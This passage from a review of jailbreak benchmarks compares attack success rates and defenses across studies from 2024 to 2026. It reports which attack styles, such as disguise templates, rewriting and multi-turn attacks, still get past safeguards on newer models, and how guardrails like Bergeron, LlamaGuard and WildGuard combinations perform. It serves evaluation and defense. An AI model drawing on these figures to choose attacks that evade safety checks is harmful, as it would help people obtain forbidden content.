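The per-attack counts also suggest an experiment that the authors did not run. LLM Guard and Bergeron have different weaknesses, and a prompt would have to pass both if a developer used them together. For each attack on Vicuna, the number that passes both can be no higher than the smaller of the two published counts. If the results repeated, the average DPR would be at most 19.7%, compared with 29.13% for Bergeron alone, and the pooled DPR at most 14.5%. The two defenses blocked 22 harmless prompts between them at most, so the BSR would still be at least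 97.3%. (These are also calculations from the paper's tables.)

### How many questions stayed protected

The study reports attack results by question but defense results by prompt, so it is hard to tell how well a defense works against an attacker who tries more than once and needs only one prompt to pass. On Vicuna, Bergeron stopped 68% of the template prompts, but 4,213 still passed, an average of about 70 for each of the 60 questions.

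Xu and colleagues do not report how many questions stayed protected. Each question was tried with 385 templates, so the 4,213 passing prompts must come from at least 11 questions, and the real number is probably much higher. Bergeron looks better on the other two models, where 61 template prompts passed on Llama and 314 on GPT-3.5. But even 314 averages about five per question, which could mean that most questions were still exposed or that a few accounted for nearly all the failures. Xu and colleagues had the data to calculate an ASR with each defense in place, which would have shown how many questions were still exposed.

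### Answer quality, cost and grading

Xu and colleagues scored response quality under three defenses and report "minor variance" among them. Xu repeats the point in the thesis.

| Model | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM | Bergeron |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.13 | 7.89 | 8.01 |
| Llama | 6.21 | 5.47 | 5.65 |
| Vicuna | 2.24 | 0.75 | 4.78 |

The description is reasonable for GPT-3.5 and Llama, but on Vicuna, Bergeron's score is more than six times RA-LLM's, which is not a minor difference. The gap is also hard to explain from RA-LLM's design. RA-LLM blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts on Vicuna, but it should return the model's original answer to the rest, so the damage should be much smaller.

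Xu et al. give no scores for the undefended models, so the table cannot show how much any defense lowers quality. SmoothLLM scored higher than Bergeron on two of the three models, so Bergeron is not the best choice on every measure. *PandaGuard* (2025), a later benchmark of 49 models, likewise found no defense that was best on all dimensions.

Xu and colleagues warn that Bergeron is expensive to run because it makes extra calls to language models, and that its fixed review instructions make it less reliable. They found SmoothLLM and RA-LLM much slower than the other defenses because they repeat their checks. They publish no prices or running times for any defense.

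Pisano and colleagues give lower estimates of Bergeron's overhead. They estimate that having Mistral review GPT-3.5 adds about 33% to the computation for an attack prompt and 10% for a harmless one. But they assume that GPT-3.5 has 175 billion parameters and Mistral 7 billion, so the two reviews add relatively little. For a harmless prompt, they count an average of 1.02 calls to the guarded model and two to the reviewer. If both models have 7 billion parameters, as when Mistral guards Llama or Vicuna, the same method gives about three times the computation of the guarded model alone. Bergeron therefore adds proportionally less computation to a large model than to the small ones on which the study mostly tested it.

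Xu et al. (2024) also point out that researchers grade defenses inconsistently. Several defenses, including SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, use preset lists of phrases to detect refusals or attacks, and these lists misclassify harmless replies such as "I'm sorry, I do not understand." GPT-4 also makes mistakes as a grader. In one example from the paper, it labeled a response unsafe for criticizing a video game that promoted violence.

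## How later researchers have used and extended the study

Other researchers began citing the study within months, including in *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models*, a defense paper from August 2024. In their benchmark paper *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) call the study an early evaluation of nine attacks and seven defenses. They also cite it as an example of research without unified metrics and include its RoBERTa classifier among the judges that still produce false positives and false negatives.

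The most detailed assessment comes from Feiyue Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review from May 2026 by a different Xu, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They checked 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys for 13 features. They credit the study with six: attack success, attack cost, defense success, the effect of defenses on a model's usefulness, judges' agreement with humans, and judges' consistency. They mark these seven as missing:

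- attack stability, meaning how reliably an attack works when repeated
- transfer of attacks from one model to another
- the effect of attacks on a model's internal representations
- the cost of defenses
- the cost of judges
- a range of model sizes
- a range of model versions

The 2024 study scores six in this table, behind only EasyJailbreak and PandaGuard, which score eight each. But the marks are rough. EasyJailbreak is marked as measuring the cost of defenses even though it tested none, and the 2024 study is listed as a survey despite including experiments. The study's mark for attack cost is also generous, because Zihao Xu and colleagues published attempt counts and rankings but no prices or running times.

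The gap on stability would be the easiest to fill, since the 2024 experiments sent every fixed prompt five times. A different measure would be better than the review's standard deviation of success rates, which is zero both for an attack that always works and for one that never does.

### Larger benchmarks

Several groups have since run larger comparisons. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from 16 categories of forbidden content, and *PandaGuard* covered far more models than the other comparisons.

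| Study | Attacks | Defenses | Models | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zihao Xu and colleagues, 2024 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 60 |
| PandaGuard, 2025 | 19 | 9 | 49 | 100 |
| Chu and colleagues, 2025 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 160 |
| Feiyue Xu and colleagues, 2026 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 200 |
| Luo and Han, 2026 | 19 | 15 | 9 | 100, plus 200 in a final test |

The difference in scale is smaller for defenses than it appears in the table. Feiyue Xu's group tested defenses on only two of their ten models, and Luo and Han ran their main defense tests on two of their nine.

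The newer benchmarks have mostly not reused the study's materials. PandaGuard and both 2026 groups took their requests from HarmBench or JailbreakBench, two public collections, and scored the results with other judges. But Luo and Han still used the study's models, Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, to select attacks, which allows a partial check of the 2024 results.

### A partial check of the attack results

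Luo and Han fixed a major flaw in the 2024 comparison, the unequal number of tries. They gave all attacks of the same type the same maximum number of queries per request, q, and scored them like this:

ASR@max_q = Σ_d max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v}) / |D|

D is the set of requests, Q_{d,n,v} is the n-th try of variant v on request d, and I is 1 if the judge counts that try as a success. As in Xu et al. (2024), one successful try is enough for a request to count as jailbroken. An attack with many variants repeats each one fewer times, so a large template collection no longer gives it extra tries.

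They also ran the control that the 2024 study lacked, sending each request the same number of times without an attack. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of 100 requests that got past the model's safeguards. Each template row gives the highest percentage for each model from either three persona templates, which ask the model to play a character, or four disguise attacks, which hide the request in another format.

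| Attack | Query limit | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 | 58 | 4 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
| Best persona template | 5 | 100 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 1 |
| Plain request | 36 | 94 | 9 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| Best disguise attack | 36 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 60 |
| Plain request | 80 | 98 | 9 | 67 | 11 | 9 |
| GPTFuzz | 80 | 73 | 39 | 69 | 34 | 1 |
| TAP | 80 | 75 | 34 | 78 | 36 | 17 |

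Both studies tested GPTFuzz and TAP with similar limits. Their results on Llama 2 nearly match, with GPTFuzz at 39% in the later study and 43% in Xu et al. (2024), and TAP at 34% and 38%. This is encouraging because the two studies used different questions and judges.

On Vicuna, repeating the plain request succeeded more often than either attack. A high success rate on this model is therefore weak evidence of an attack's quality, and the same may be true of the 100% scores that several attacks reached on it in 2024.

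The results differ for GPT-3.5. The 2024 Parameters attack, which also used plain questions, succeeded on only about 5% of them in 615 tries each, far below GPTFuzz's 100%. Luo and Han's plain requests reached a 67% success rate in 80 tries. Their requests may have been easier, their judge more lenient, or their version of GPT-3.5 less strict. The gap between the two plain-question baselines is larger than most of the gaps between attacks.

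Even with the new control, it is still unclear how much of the Parameters attack's 71.67% success rate on Llama came from repetition. Luo and Han succeeded on 9% of requests by repeating each one 80 times. Nguyen and colleagues succeeded on 50% with 100 repetitions, or about 42% according to an informal manual reading of the answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also show how easily a ranking can change with the number of tries each attack gets. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%. When they gave DeepInception five answers per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, DeepInception won by 66% to 16%.

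The judge can matter even more. Attacks in languages with little training data, which the 2024 study left out, scored 96% across three models under refusal matching and 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. Of the 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 just translated the request back into English. (Luo and Han used a stricter judge than refusal matching, and in their tests a multilingual attack still broke 71% of requests on Llama 2, though none on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.)

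### Do fixed templates still work?

Xu et al. (2024) found that template attacks work well, but this now depends on the type of template. In Luo and Han's tests, persona templates did worse than the plain request on both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so adding the persona seems to have made these models more likely to refuse. Luo and Han, who dropped persona templates from the rest of their experiments, suggest that developers have trained newer models against fixed personas.

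Templates that disguise the request still worked. The best of them succeeded on 98% of requests with GPT-4o and 60% with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for the plain requests under the same limit.

PandaGuard's 2025 results fall somewhere in between. A persona template ranked second among its 19 attacks, but its success rate averaged only 15% across 49 models.

Feiyue Xu and colleagues found a similar split between models when they tested GPTFuzz, which they class as a template attack because it starts from complete prompts and varies them. It succeeded on 92.5% of questions with GPT-3.5 but only 1.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.0% with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It succeeded much more often on other newer models, with rates of 88.5% for DeepSeek-v3, 64% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56% for Qwen3-235B.

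Feiyue Xu's group tested whether newer models resist jailbreaks only because their developers had trained them on HarmBench, the source of the questions. The group wrote new questions that overlapped little with HarmBench. On these, GPTFuzz scored 54% on GPT-3.5 and 18% on Claude, a gap of 36 points, down from 91.5 on HarmBench. The group also fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. Average attack success against them fell by about 28 points on HarmBench and 26 on the new questions, but their HarmBench average (32.1%) was still higher than that of o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (19.8%).

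The fine-tuning experiment also suggests why this kind of attack becomes less effective. On the new questions, GPTFuzz's success rate dropped from 78% to 0% on Qwen and from 62% to 10% on Mistral. An attack that has another model rewrite the request inside an ordinary-looking task dropped only from 86% to 70% on Qwen, and hardly at all on Mistral. Training on known harmful requests may stop most template variants but do little against attacks that change the task itself.

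Some attacks succeeded more than half the time even on the most resistant models. The rewriting attack had a success rate of 79.5% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 68.5% on o1-mini, and an attack that builds up over several turns reached 53% on o1-mini. Newer models were not always more resistant. The average success rate across all 13 attacks was about 62% against DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, slightly higher than the 59% against GPT-3.5.

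These figures are imprecise, since the review gives two sets of HarmBench results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that differ by up to 21.5 points for the same attack. None of the percentages can be compared directly with those from 2024, which are based on different questions, a different judge and a different way of counting attempts.

### Has Bergeron kept its first place?

None of these later benchmarks seems to have tested Bergeron, so its 2024 result remains neither confirmed nor contradicted. PandaGuard does not include it, and it is missing from both the five defenses that Feiyue Xu's group tested and their catalog of 20. Luo and Han did not test it against attacks either. They left out methods that use a second model to revise the answer, which is half of what Bergeron does.

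Feiyue Xu and colleagues measured defenses by the share of successful attacks they remove:

ν = (α − α_d) / α

where α is the attack success rate without the defense and α_d is the rate with it. This builds in the comparison with an undefended model that the 2024 replays lacked. The averages below are calculated from their results and give each of the 13 attacks equal weight.

| Defense | How it works | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
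|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Classifies prompts by the internal activations they cause in a model | 88% | 92% |
| CircuitBreaker | Fine-tunes the model itself | 71% | 77% |
| LlamaGuard | Screens text with a separate safety model | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | Rewrites answers with a second model | 45% | 39% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 31% | 91% |

Hidden State Guard had the best average on both models, but it reduced successes by only 32% and 46% for the multi-turn attack, and by 20% and 49% for a multilingual attack. CircuitBreaker did better against the multilingual attack on both models. SelfReminder added almost no overhead and nearly matched Hidden State Guard's average on Llama, but it did little for Mistral. Like Bergeron, it depends on the guarded model following added instructions.

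Aligner is the most similar of the five to Bergeron, and its results are not encouraging for that approach. It added nearly 30 seconds per response, compared with about 3 for Hidden State Guard and less than 1 for LlamaGuard, and made the model worse at ordinary tasks. Bergeron could still do better because it checks the prompt as well as the answer.

Xu et al. (2024) found that LLM Guard blocked most template prompts but almost none of PAIR's. A later test of LlamaGuard, an unrelated product, showed a similar pattern. It removed more than 95% of GPTFuzz's successes on both Mistral and Llama, but only 25% of PAIR's on Mistral and none on Llama. Chu and colleagues likewise found that heuristic attacks can have high success rates but are easy for defenses to stop.

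### Combining defenses

None of these groups found a defense that is best in every respect. Luo and Han report that Wang and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion after testing nine guardrails against nine attacks. In their review, Feiyue Xu's group proposes combining defenses as future work, and Luo and Han combined them systematically.

Later researchers first discarded defenses and combinations that hurt answers to harmless prompts too much. They then tested the rest against five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and combined the best defenses from different stages of processing. The strongest single defense, a 7-billion-parameter guard model called WildGuard that screened prompts, cut attack success by an average of 79.9%. A perplexity filter, the only type of defense carried over from Xu et al. (2024) at this stage, cut it by 19.2%.

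They recommend three combinations for different needs:

| Combination | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| WildGuard and a much smaller input guard | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

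The middle option looks like the best tradeoff for anyone who has enough memory to run it. Its protection is less than three points below that of the largest combination, with under a quarter of the delay.

The combinations also cut attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested with HarmBench's 200 requests. The two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to look borderline, and the smallest rejected 1.2%. Without a defense, neither model rejected any of them.

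These results share a weakness with the 2024 defense tests. Luo and Han chose their five attacks based on how well the attacks worked on undefended models, and they acknowledge that this selection may leave out attacks aimed at a particular defense.

### The newest models

None of these benchmarks includes success rates for the strongest models of 2026. Luo and Han tested some of these models in pilot runs and found attack success near zero, which left too little to compare. They also left them out because testing them at scale is expensive, and because a provider may tighten its filters for an account that repeatedly breaks the rules, so the same test could give different results from one run to the next.

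A near-zero success rate is a large change from 2024, when two attacks succeeded on all or nearly all questions for all three models. But Luo and Han studied only direct, single-message attacks, and multi-turn attacks were among the most effective in the review by Feiyue Xu and colleagues.
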